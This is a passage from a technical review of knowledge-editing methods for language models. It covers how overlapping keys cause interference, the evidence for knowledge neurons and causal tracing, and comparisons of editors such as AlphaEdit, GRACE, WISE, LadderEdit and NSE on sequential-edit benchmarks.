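Multiplying the keys by C^(−1/2), known as whitening, rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. Two facts have zero overlap exactly when their whitened keys are perpendicular. If that were true of every pair, each edit would leave all other facts intact, however long the sequence. Otherwise, the earliest edits are the most exposed because the most edits follow them. In a sequence of 1,000, 999 later edits could disturb the first.

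Hu and colleagues conclude that lossless editing is possible only without superposition. Editing could also be lossless if the shifts from different edits cancelled out, but an editor can't rely on that.

To measure the overlaps in practice, they took 128 CounterFact facts that all their models completed correctly. They recorded the key at the last subject token in every layer of 11 models, from GPT2-Small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. Most were close to zero and a few were large.

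Small overlaps between keys are expected, because two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a GPT2-Small layer typically have a dot product of about 0.018. That is close to the 0.02 in the earlier coin-toss example, so even almost perpendicular keys offer limited protection over a long sequence of edits. Hu and colleagues say that the interference grows linearly with the number of edits, but overlaps centered on zero should partly cancel, as they do in that example.

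Facts seem to overlap less in larger models. Within the same family, larger models had a distribution of overlaps with higher kurtosis (a sharper peak and longer tails), which Hu and colleagues interpret as weaker superposition. But kurtosis is an imperfect measure of interference because it would stay the same if every overlap doubled. The largest overlaps are more informative. In the first layer, the twentieth-highest overlap was 0.61 in GPT2-Small, 0.53 in GPT2-Medium, 0.35 in GPT2-Large and 0.07 in GPT-J.

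GPT-J's first layer also had seven pairs with an overlap of 1.00, while the next highest overlap was 0.13. One pair was the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and another was Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues interpret such pairs as closely related facts that the model has bound together. They argue that editing this layer to make Mayakovsky's native language French would also change Bukovsky's.

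There is probably a simpler explanation. In all seven pairs, the two subjects end in the same letters or digits, and so very likely in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and MLP in parallel, so its first MLP layer receives only the embedding of the current token, and the same token produces the same key regardless of the fact. Editing methods normally change later layers, where the vector at that token can carry information about the whole name.

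Another of their results helps to interpret MicroEdit's 18%. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between raw activations did not. Two facts can therefore look entangled in the raw activations even though their whitened keys, which ROME uses, are nearly perpendicular.

Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, and its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them. This confirms that damage accumulates, but the test didn't compare facts with high and low overlap. Their conclusion that superposition is the fundamental reason lifelong editing fails seems too strong. Every editor starts with the same overlaps in the same model, yet results differ greatly, as they did for PRUNE with and without the keys of earlier edits. Superposition probably prevents editors of this kind from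 isolating a fact perfectly, but how fast the damage builds up depends heavily on the editor.

### Do particular neurons hold facts?

The simplest way to picture entanglement is that each fact is stored in a few neurons, some of which also store other facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that models store facts this way, in two to five "knowledge neurons" each. They found these neurons by raising each one's activation from zero to its normal value and adding up how sensitive the probability of the right answer was to the change at each step.

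Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that the same method works just as well for grammar. In BERT, a language model from 2018, it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which isn't plural but often appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neurons track which words occur together.

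Editing the neurons also had a limited effect on the output, reversing the model's grammatical choice in at most 5.2% of cases. In earlier tests that the paper cites, the same kind of edit succeeded on 1.7% to 47.9% of facts, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues found ROME much more reliable but still superficial. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT2-XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

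*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found a similar weakness with negation. It made little difference whether a sentence said that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue "is" or "is not" English, both when making the edit and when testing it. The edit apparently linked her name to "English" largely regardless of the words in between.

Researchers disagree about whether MLP layers store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites the editing and probing studies as strong evidence that they do. The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. A layer could store the association between Canada and Ottawa in only one direction. That would be enough to answer many questions, and it would explain why the edit didn't carry over to the reversed sentence.

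Later work gives less support to the narrower claim that each fact has a few fixed neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that for some facts, the neurons that matter depend on the query. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated Dai's method on the last MLP layer of GPT2-Small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Silencing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, when removing a stored fact should have lowered it. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information that arrives from elsewhere, but the test covered only one layer of a small model, and Dai's original work used BERT.

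In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence for specialized neurons. They looked for neurons specific to a person, place or other entity. For each of 200 popular entities, they ranked the neurons of Qwen2.5-7B by how strongly and consistently each one responded to prompts about that entity. They then reversed the sign of the top neuron's activation and increased its size. For 131 of the 200 entities, the model lost much of its knowledge of that entity, while its knowledge of others stayed nearly intact. Changing the top neuron for Barack Obama lowered his normalized recall score from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

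Activating a single neuron could also restore knowledge about an entity. Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with "X" and activated its neuron at that position. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the best activation strength for each entity, which probably inflates the 63.3% figure. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other models.

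Even with these neurons, an editor couldn't isolate a single fact. Obama's neuron affects access to his spouse, his birthplace and everything else the model stores about him, so changing its output could alter all of these. Some entities also share a neuron. The method selected one neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one for both Japan and the Empire of Japan.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, small groups of neurons handled steps such as getting from a city to its state. So a few neurons can control a behavior, but an editor would also need those neurons to serve no other purpose, which these results don't show.

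### Does it help to know where a fact is?

ROME's designers used their noise-and-restore experiment, known as causal tracing, to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, edited each at several layers, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found the fact.

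Tracing results did little to predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

There was little variation to explain, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But tracing was hardly more useful when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

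They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, which is not necessarily the best place to change it. They still credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

Hase and colleagues also concluded that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help to change its behavior. Niu and colleagues accepted the tracing result but rejected this conclusion. They argued that researchers had studied too little of the mechanism, and that an account including attention and whole circuits would lead to better control.

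Later work supports parts of both positions. Benz and colleagues found that tracing can point to different layers when the same fact is worded differently. For the Eiffel Tower's location, it pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20, although results tended to fall in the same broad region.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject for the model to answer correctly. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model and replaced the activations in the other layers with those from a different subject. On average, recall needed about five layers in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Qwen3-8B, and these were often not adjacent.

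For more than 80% of the facts in each model, they also found a second set of layers, usually deeper, that could produce the same answer. They propose that an edit succeeds by changing a step that recall has to go through, wherever the fact is stored. However, they didn't edit any facts, and it's unclear whether models normally use the second set of layers.

A successful edit is also weak evidence of where something is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used a standard method to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed most linked to it. The best edits to those heads worked about as well as tuning the whole model. But so did the best edits to 16 heads chosen at random, and 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads each did so when edited alone. The study tested truthfulness in attention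 heads rather than facts in MLP layers, but it still weakens the argument that MLP layers must store facts because editing them works.

Locating a fact with causal tracing also doesn't seem to help an editor limit changes to neighboring facts. When Hase and colleagues repeated their analysis with a score for those changes, tracing was again almost useless for choosing a layer to edit.

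## How did earlier methods try to keep edits from interfering?

Locating a fact does little to protect its neighbors, so most editing methods after ROME were designed to limit interference in other ways. Some restrict the update so that it can change less of the model's existing behavior. Others freeze the weights and store the edits in a separate memory.

### Confining an update to unused directions

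MEMIT keeps the average disturbance of old outputs small. AlphaEdit aims for no disturbance at all. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from K₀, the matrix of keys to preserve, which they estimate from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. An update Δ leaves the outputs for these keys unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit therefore looks for directions that no preserved key uses and lets the update respond only to those:

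1. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the preserved keys' squared components along it.
2. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix Û. They span what is called the null space.
3. Form the projection P = ÛÛᵀ, which keeps only the part of a key that lies in the null space.
4. Use ΔP instead of Δ.

To see why this works, take any column q of Û. Its eigenvalue is zero, so

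‖K₀ᵀq‖² = qᵀK₀K₀ᵀq = 0

Every preserved key is therefore perpendicular to q. This holds for all the columns, so ÛᵀK₀ = 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔÛ(ÛᵀK₀) = WK₀

The change vanishes on the preserved keys whatever Δ is, so the editor no longer needs a separate term for them. It minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The three terms fit the new facts, keep the update small and discourage changes to earlier edits. Setting the derivative to zero gives

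ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

In the two-neuron layer from the discussion of ROME, the matrix C has eigenvalues 10 and 1, so its null space contains only the zero vector and AlphaEdit could not change anything. Eigenvalues in real models are rarely zero either, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. In the small example, a cutoff of 2 would let AlphaEdit edit along the direction (0.8, −0.6). An exact edit along it no longer affects the common key, whose overlap falls from 0.09 to 0, but the rare key's overlap goes from −0.64 to −0.75. Compared with ROME, AlphaEdit can therefore cause more interference with facts that the sample hardly represents.

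The method still did much better than MEMIT. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of edited prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Scores on six language tasks held up through 3,000 edits. But the score on neighboring facts fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9, so protecting the sampled keys did not protect all other facts.

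### What happens as the free space fills?

An edit can only use the part of its key that lies in the null space. For a first edit with key k\*, AlphaEdit's formula installs this fraction of the residual:

s / (1 + s), where s = ‖Pk\*‖²

The edit moves the output 90% of the way to its target if s is 9, but only 20% if s is 0.25. Earlier edits further limit what a new edit can change. Once their projected keys span the whole null space, only a zero update leaves all of them unchanged. AlphaEdit penalizes changes to earlier edits rather than forbidding them, so it can still add facts after that point, but each new fact then weakens old ones somewhat.

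*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often the new CounterFact answer was more probable than the old one, so 50% is about chance.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
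| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but they didn't test this, and the results fit it poorly. GPT-J's keys are more than twice as long as GPT2-XL's, yet both models were at chance by 5,000 edits. A full null space also wouldn't become empty again, so saturation doesn't explain GPT-J's recovery. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error.

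Other tests suggest that the number of separate updates matters as well as the number of facts. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to add 20,000 ZsRE facts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 200 updates, and it scored 86.1% on the edited questions. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to add 8,000 facts to Llama-3-8B one at a time, and it scored 16.2%. The model matters too, as AlphaEdit scored zero on Mistral-7B after Ma and colleagues' 200 updates.

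AlphaEdit also depends on details of the model's architecture. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, it succeeded on only 45% of edited CounterFact prompts in Gemma-2-2B. They think the likely cause is a normalization step after each MLP layer, which rescales the layer's output before it reaches the residual stream.

### Matching the result of a joint update

Adding 10,000 facts at once with MEMIT does much less damage than making 10,000 separate edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed this gap by asking how large the edited matrix can become after t single edits. They assume that keys have length at most C_k, residuals have length at most C_r, and the keys cover every direction with an average strength of at least α.

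If the editor ignores earlier edits, each update can add the same fixed amount, and the limit on the total grows in proportion to t. If it includes the keys of earlier edits, the matrix inside the inverse grows with each step. The t-th update can then add at most C_rC_k/(αt), and the total is at most

(C_rC_k/α) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t) ≤ (C_rC_k/α) · (1 + log t)

A joint update adds at most C_rC_k/α, however many facts it contains. The limit for an editor that includes earlier keys is 1 + log t times as large, which is about 10.2 times after 10,000 edits.

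As *The Labyrinth and the Thread* showed, a sequential editor matches the joint result exactly if its target values stay the same. Leaving out the weights on old and new facts, Liu and colleagues' update for the next fact is

W_new = W_old + (v − W_old k) kᵀA⁻¹

where k and v are the new key and value, and A is the sum of kkᵀ over the preserved keys and all edits so far, including this one. To keep the targets from drifting, the editor stores a copy of the original model and takes every key and target value from it. This matters in long sequences. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT with earlier keys but recomputed targets broke down at around 6,000, when the norm of its weights rose steeply and its accuracy on a sentiment task fell.

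The version that matches joint updates lasted longer. After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, these were its scores:

| Dataset | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

The 8.8 is hard to interpret without a score for the unedited model. If it measures how often the top answer is correct, the unedited model probably scored low too, since an unedited Llama-3-8B scored 21.7 on a strict measure of that kind in the HiEdit paper. If it measures agreement with the original model, almost all the neighboring answers changed. Most of the loss came early in either case, because the score was already 11.3 after 1,000 edits.

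The guarantee is exact only when the editor changes a single layer, or several layers with independent targets, but MEMIT normally computes each layer's update after changing the layers below. The bounds also assume that keys and residuals stay limited in size. Both can grow with the weights as a model approaches collapse, so the bounds don't rule out the explosive growth that the experiments found in other editors.

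### Removing what the edits have in common

Ma and colleagues explain the stability of a different family of editors, which includes UltraEdit and RLEdit. For each new fact, these editors compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which indicates how the output should change. They then normalize the gradient using a running mean and variance from all the edits so far. Ma and colleagues call this lifelong normalization. In its full form, it turns a gradient g into

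g̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (g − m)

where m is the running mean and Σ̂ the running covariance. The editor then fits an update to the normalized gradients, with a penalty on the update's size.

Subtracting the mean helps because gradients for different facts share a part. Suppose each gradient has a part specific to its fact, of length 1 and in a random direction, and a shared part of length 0.3. Over 1,000 edits, the specific parts add up to a length of about √1000 ≈ 32, but the shared parts add up to 300. Subtracting the mean removes the shared part, so the total grows far more slowly.

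Their main theorem makes three claims about the expected behavior of the updates:

- The part of an update that comes from an error in the running mean shrinks as the estimate of the mean improves.
- The size of the remaining part stays below a fixed limit.
- Updates for unrelated facts become perpendicular to each other as the sequence gets longer.

The theorem assumes that edits come independently from one distribution and that the gradient statistics drift ever more slowly. Ma and colleagues can't observe the true statistics, but their running estimates settled quickly. The limit applies to each update, not to their sum, which could still grow with the square root of the number of updates. The theorem also doesn't cover particular facts from pretraining. This kind of editor has no equivalent of K₀ and protects old knowledge only by keeping its updates small and varied.

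Their own editor, StableEdit, adds a few warm-up edits to get the running statistics started and uses the full covariance instead of separate variances. With 100 facts per update, it scored as follows on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Edits | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 from ZsRE | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 |
| 17,000 from WikiBigEdit | 81.2 | 76.0 | 45.2 |
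| 500,000 from WikiBigEdit | 72.4 | 66.9 | 53.8 |

Thede and colleagues collected real Wikidata changes to make WikiBigEdit. The scores for unrelated questions need careful interpretation. The unedited model scored only 38.9 on ZsRE's unrelated questions, so a rise to 48.2 means that many answers changed, even if for the better. The edits may have taught the model the short answer format that the test expects.

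Ma and colleagues also describe a "dramatic collapse" when they removed normalization. On Mistral-7B, the score for edited questions fell from 78.9 to 39.1, the same as the unedited model's score, and the other scores also returned to their original levels. Without normalization, this editor seems to have changed almost nothing. The ablation therefore shows that normalization makes the updates effective, but provides little evidence about whether it prevents damage. Later edits worked better when they followed earlier ones than when the sequence began halfway through, which is better evidence that normalization contributes to stability.

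### Choosing different layers for each fact

HiEdit also uses gradients, but it changes only some of the layers for each fact. It extends RLEdit, which trains a separate network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight update. HiEdit adds a second network that scores each candidate layer using the gradients from all of them, then selects a fixed number of layers. A network like RLEdit's then computes updates for only those layers.

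The two networks learn together on practice sequences. The network that computes updates is rewarded for installing the new answer, retaining recent edits and leaving unrelated predictions unchanged. The network that selects layers receives that reward minus the reward that updating all the layers would have earned, so it learns to leave out layers where an update does more harm than good.

Wang and colleagues made 8,000 single ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B and compared HiEdit with RLEdit and with a version that chose layers at random during both training and editing:

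| Editor | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit, all candidate layers | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 70.7 |
| Random layers | 80.1 | 78.3 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 75.2 |

The choice of layers hardly affected whether an edit worked, much as Hase and colleagues' tests would suggest, but it clearly affected answers to unrelated questions. It is less clear that different facts need different layers. HiEdit chose layer 13 for more than 88% of facts, so a fixed set of good layers might do nearly as well, and comparing HiEdit with random layers doesn't test that. HiEdit favored layers 20 and 24 for music and 14 and 15 for diseases, which suggests some specialization, but this result came from just 32 facts.

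In a longer run of 20,000 edits, HiEdit continued to perform well on general language tasks, while other editors declined sharply after 5,000. The CounterFact dataset was much harder. After 8,000 edits, Wang and colleagues found that the new answer was the model's top choice on 31.7% of edited prompts with HiEdit and 11.6% with AlphaEdit.

### Looking up an edit by distance

A side memory avoids most of these problems because the original weights never change, but it is hard to decide when to use it. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) introduced GRACE, which keeps a list called a codebook at one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a replacement value for the layer's output, and a radius. The key is the activation vector that an edited question produces at the input to that layer.

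To add an edit, GRACE finds the stored key closest to the new question's activation:

1. If the new activation is well outside that key's radius, GRACE adds an entry with a small starting radius. It trains the entry's value by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer.
2. If the activation is close to the key and both have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the key's radius.
3. If it is close but the answers differ, GRACE splits the region. It adds a new entry and shrinks both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

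When a question arrives later, GRACE again finds the closest key. If the question falls inside that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's normal output. Otherwise the layer's output is unchanged.

An edited question produces the same activation that GRACE stored as its key, because nothing before that layer has changed. The distance to the key is zero, so the edit works however many others follow, which explains the near-perfect reliability. Locality is also near-perfect because an unrelated question's activation usually falls outside the small radius around every key, and the model then gives its original answer.

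An edit applies to a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's activation also falls within the radius, and that activation depends on wording as well as meaning. Suppose "What university did Watts Humphrey take part in?" is 3 away from the stored key. "What university did Desmond Doss attend?" might be only 2 away, because it shares more of the original wording. A radius of 1 excludes the paraphrase, but any radius large enough to include it also returns Humphrey's university for the question about Doss. GRACE's small starting radius favors locality.

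*LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in three models. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, GRACE scored 1.00 on both edited and unrelated questions in all three, but its paraphrase scores were 0.34 on Llama-3-8B, 0.04 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 on Mistral-7B. The 0.34 may not reflect any transfer of the edits to paraphrases, because an unedited Llama-3-8B scored 36% on ZsRE paraphrases in Fang and colleagues' tests, which give credit for partly correct answers.

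### Learning when to use the edited path

WISE replaces the stored points with a trained switch. It copies the output matrix W of one MLP layer, usually a later one, and trains only the copy, W′. For an activation vector a, it computes

score = ‖(W′ − W)a‖

The layer uses W′ if the score is above a threshold and W otherwise. Since W′ − W is the accumulated edit Δ, the score is the size of the shift the edits would cause. In ROME, that shift is the side effect on an unrelated question. WISE measures the shift first and leaves out the edits when it is small.

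For this to work, edited questions must produce large shifts and other questions small ones. WISE therefore adds a term to its training loss that raises the scores of edited questions, lowers those of sampled unrelated questions, and keeps a margin between them. The threshold is the lowest score among the edits so far. A paraphrase can pass the threshold without being close to any stored key if it activates enough of what the edit responds to.

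All the edits still share one copied matrix, so they can interfere with each other. WISE divides the edits into groups, trains each group on a different random subset of the matrix's entries, and then merges the results. Another version keeps several copies and uses the one with the highest score.

In Yu and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B, WISE scored 0.55 on edited questions, 0.52 on paraphrases and 1.00 on unrelated questions after 2,000 edits. Its edits carried over to new wording much better than GRACE's, but it retained far fewer edits than GRACE did. After 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B, WISE scored 0.43 on edited questions and 0.41 on paraphrases.

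MELO avoids sharing weights between batches of edits. It uses LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. MELO divides these thin matrices into blocks and trains a different block for each batch. It also keeps an index of activation vectors (the "neurons" in its full name, neuron-indexed dynamic LoRA), grouped into clusters that each have a center, a radius and a pointer to a block. If a new question's activation vector falls within the radius of the nearest cluster, MELO activates that cluster's block. Otherwise, it activates no block.

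Since the blocks don't overlap, training one can't damage another. But the index still has to find the right block, so MELO has the same problem with distances as GRACE. On Llama-3-8B, MELO's score for edited questions fell from 0.81 after 100 edits to 0.55 after 2,000, and its score for paraphrases fell from 0.76 to 0.49.

### What does a separate adapter for every fact cost?

Yu and colleagues fully separated the edits by training one LoRA adapter per fact. For 10,000 facts on Llama-3-8B, the adapters took up 100.93 GB, or about 10 MB each. The model itself takes up about 16 GB at the usual 16-bit precision.

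LadderEdit compresses each adapter after training. It breaks the adapter into simple parts, as Zhang and colleagues did with whole weight matrices, and predicts how few of the strongest parts it needs to keep. It then tests the compressed adapter on the edited prompt, some paraphrases and some unrelated questions. If the adapter fails, LadderEdit restores one part at a time until the adapter passes or is back to full size.

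One part of the adapter was enough for 81% of ZsRE edits and 76% of CounterFact edits, and only 3% to 5% needed all of it. This reduced the storage for 10,000 facts to 19.44 GB, a little more than the model takes up, but increased the time to add each fact from 86 to 124 milliseconds. Storage still grows with every edit, and at the same rate 50,000 facts would need about 97 GB.

After 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B, LadderEdit scored 0.75 on edited questions, 0.84 on paraphrases and 0.98 on unrelated ones. These scores leave out the hardest step, which is finding the right edit for each question. In the main tests, Yu and colleagues gave LadderEdit the correct adapter, while GRACE, WISE and MELO had to find the right edit. The comparison shows how well compressed adapters preserve edits, but not that LadderEdit is the better complete system.

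A smaller test did include a search step. With 1,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, LadderEdit's average score fell from 0.95 to between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the search model. The loss was modest, but the search covered only 1,000 adapters. It also always returned an adapter, so the test didn't include cases where none should be used.

### What each strategy gives up

Constrained weight updates don't change the model's size or speed, but all the facts have to share the same matrices. Joint-equivalent updates and normalization delay the resulting losses but don't remove the limit on capacity. StableEdit scored nine points lower on edited WikiBigEdit questions after 500,000 edits than after 17,000.

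These editors also need preparation. AlphaEdit has to collect keys and compute a projection for each edited layer, and HiEdit has to train two networks before its first real edit. The editor that matches joint updates has to keep the original model. StableEdit needs only a few warm-up edits, which can come from another field. Replacing general facts with medical ones for the warm-up changed its scores by an average of 0.43 points. StableEdit takes 0.10 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

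Side memories can protect unrelated answers almost perfectly, but they have other weaknesses. GRACE's edits don't carry over to paraphrases. WISE uses a fixed amount of storage and loses edits as its matrix fills. Separate adapters preserve both the edits and their paraphrases, but their storage grows with every fact, and a search has to find the right adapter.

None of these weight editors limits how many neurons an update changes. HiEdit selects whole layers. AlphaEdit confines updates to unused directions, but its projection mixes neurons, so an update usually changes the output weights of almost every neuron in the layer.

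## Does updating only selected neurons of the original model help?

Neuron-level editors change the output weights of only the neurons they select for a fact, and they need no added module. They offer a fairly direct test of whether editors do harm mainly by overshooting, which means changing weights that a fact doesn't need. If so, leaving those weights alone should protect other facts, even though the selected neurons are still polysemantic. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports better locality with one such editor, FiNE. Two others, NSE and NMKE, apply the idea to long sequences of edits.

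### What does leaving neurons out change?

Let S be the set of selected neurons and k_S the part of a key k that lies on them. If ROME could change only those neurons' columns, its edit would shift the output for k by

Δk = r · (uᵀk_S) / (uᵀk\*_S)

where u now has entries for the selected neurons only. If a fact activates none of these neurons, k_S is zero and the output for that fact doesn't change at all. This holds even for facts missing from the editor's sample, which AlphaEdit's projection can't promise.

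However, the editor has fewer ways to protect facts that share a selected neuron. In the two-neuron example for ROME, changing the second neuron's column cut the common key's shift from 0.60 to 0.09 of a residual, even though the edited fact didn't activate that neuron. An editor restricted to the first neuron can't make that change.

More generally, an unrestricted editor can make every update that a restricted one can, so selecting neurons can't reduce the smallest possible disturbance to the sample text used to estimate C. Any benefit must come from something else, such as preserving facts that the sample hardly represents or slowing the growth of the weights.

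### Choosing the most active neurons

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, built NSE by changing MEMIT in three ways.

The first is "weights rewinding". MEMIT searches for the target vector z in the model as earlier edits have left it. NSE runs this search with the original weights:

z = h + δ, where δ makes f₀ most likely to give the new answer

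For this it needs only the original copies of the matrices it edits, or a set of targets computed in advance.

The second change is neuron selection. NSE scores each neuron by the size of its activation, |k_j|, and takes the smallest set S for which

Σ_(j in S) |k_j| ≥ p · Σ_j |k_j|, with p = 0.8

If four neurons had activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1, NSE would select the first two, which supply 80% of the total. It then solves MEMIT's least-squares problem for the selected columns alone:

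Δ_S = R K_Sᵀ (C_S + K_SK_Sᵀ)⁻¹

K_S holds the selected entries of the new keys, and C_S holds the matching rows and columns of C₀. NSE also adds the keys of earlier edits to C₀ as editing continues.

Third, after a pass through the layers, NSE measures the remaining gap ‖z − h‖ for each fact and re-edits any fact whose gap is still too large (above 2.5 for Llama-3-8B). It skips facts with a gap above 50, since forcing them in could damage the model.

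The table shows scores on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with the same setup.

| Editor | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, in Fang and colleagues | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| NSE | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 |
| NSE without neuron selection | 96.0 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
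| NSE without rewinding | 98.9 | 91.2 | 76.6 |
| NSE without repeated passes | 95.7 | 76.9 | 87.6 |

NSE almost fully preserved the neighboring facts, unlike AlphaEdit, but NSE's edits carried over to paraphrases less often. Neuron selection contributed almost nothing to this preservation. Without selection, the score on neighboring facts stayed the same on Llama-3-8B and rose slightly on GPT2-XL (from 72.1 to 73.1) and GPT-J (from 79.0 to 79.1).

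Rewinding made the main difference, adding 5 to 11 points on the three models. Some of that protection may come from weaker edits, since paraphrase scores on Llama-3-8B were 13 points higher without rewinding. The sequential editors that match a joint update also rely mainly on rewinding and the keys of earlier edits. These two features probably explain most of NSE's advantage over MEMIT, which has neither.

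Jiang and colleagues also varied p, which gives another test of overshooting. If changing extra neurons did most of the harm, the score for neighboring facts should fall as p rises. Instead, it rose from 87.3 at p = 0.1 to 89.0 at p = 0.9 in batches of 200. In batches of 10, it rose from 87.1 to 87.9, peaking at 88.5 at p = 0.5. Editing success stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, so updating a small group of very active neurons is enough to install an answer, but it doesn't seem to protect other facts.

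How the neurons were chosen also made little difference. When Jiang and colleagues ranked them by the size of their weights or by their contribution to the residual stream, the scores on neighboring facts changed by less than half a point on each model. They didn't try a random selection.

After 3,000 edits with NSE, Llama-3-8B still scored close to the original model on six language tasks, including MMLU, while its scores with ROME and MEMIT had fallen sharply after 1,000 to 2,000 edits. This result supports NSE as a whole, but without the same test for a version that updates every neuron, it gives little evidence of whether selecting neurons helps. NSE takes 6.2 seconds per edit on this model, compared with 5.5 for MEMIT.

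One of the paper's sample texts also shows a limit of these scores. An edit changed the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. After 2,000 edits with NSE, Llama-3-8B fluently gave the new answer, then added that she was a British actress born in London. It may have generated these details only because they fit its first sentence. CounterFact's neighboring prompts can't detect such changes because they are about other people.

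### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

A very active neuron doesn't necessarily contribute to the answer. In NMKE, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, built on AlphaEdit, the selection depends on an attribution score instead. Neuron i adds the vector s_i = a_i v_i to the residual stream x. NMKE amplifies this vector by a factor λ (10 or 30 in the tests) and calculates how much more likely the target token y becomes:

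importance of i = log p(y | x + λs_i) − log p(y | x)

It converts both vectors directly into token probabilities, as if no layers followed. That is a rough approximation for layers 4 to 8 of a 32-layer model, where NMKE makes its edits. *One Mask to Rule Them All* found that most of the effect of MEMIT edits to such layers appears only in much later attention layers.

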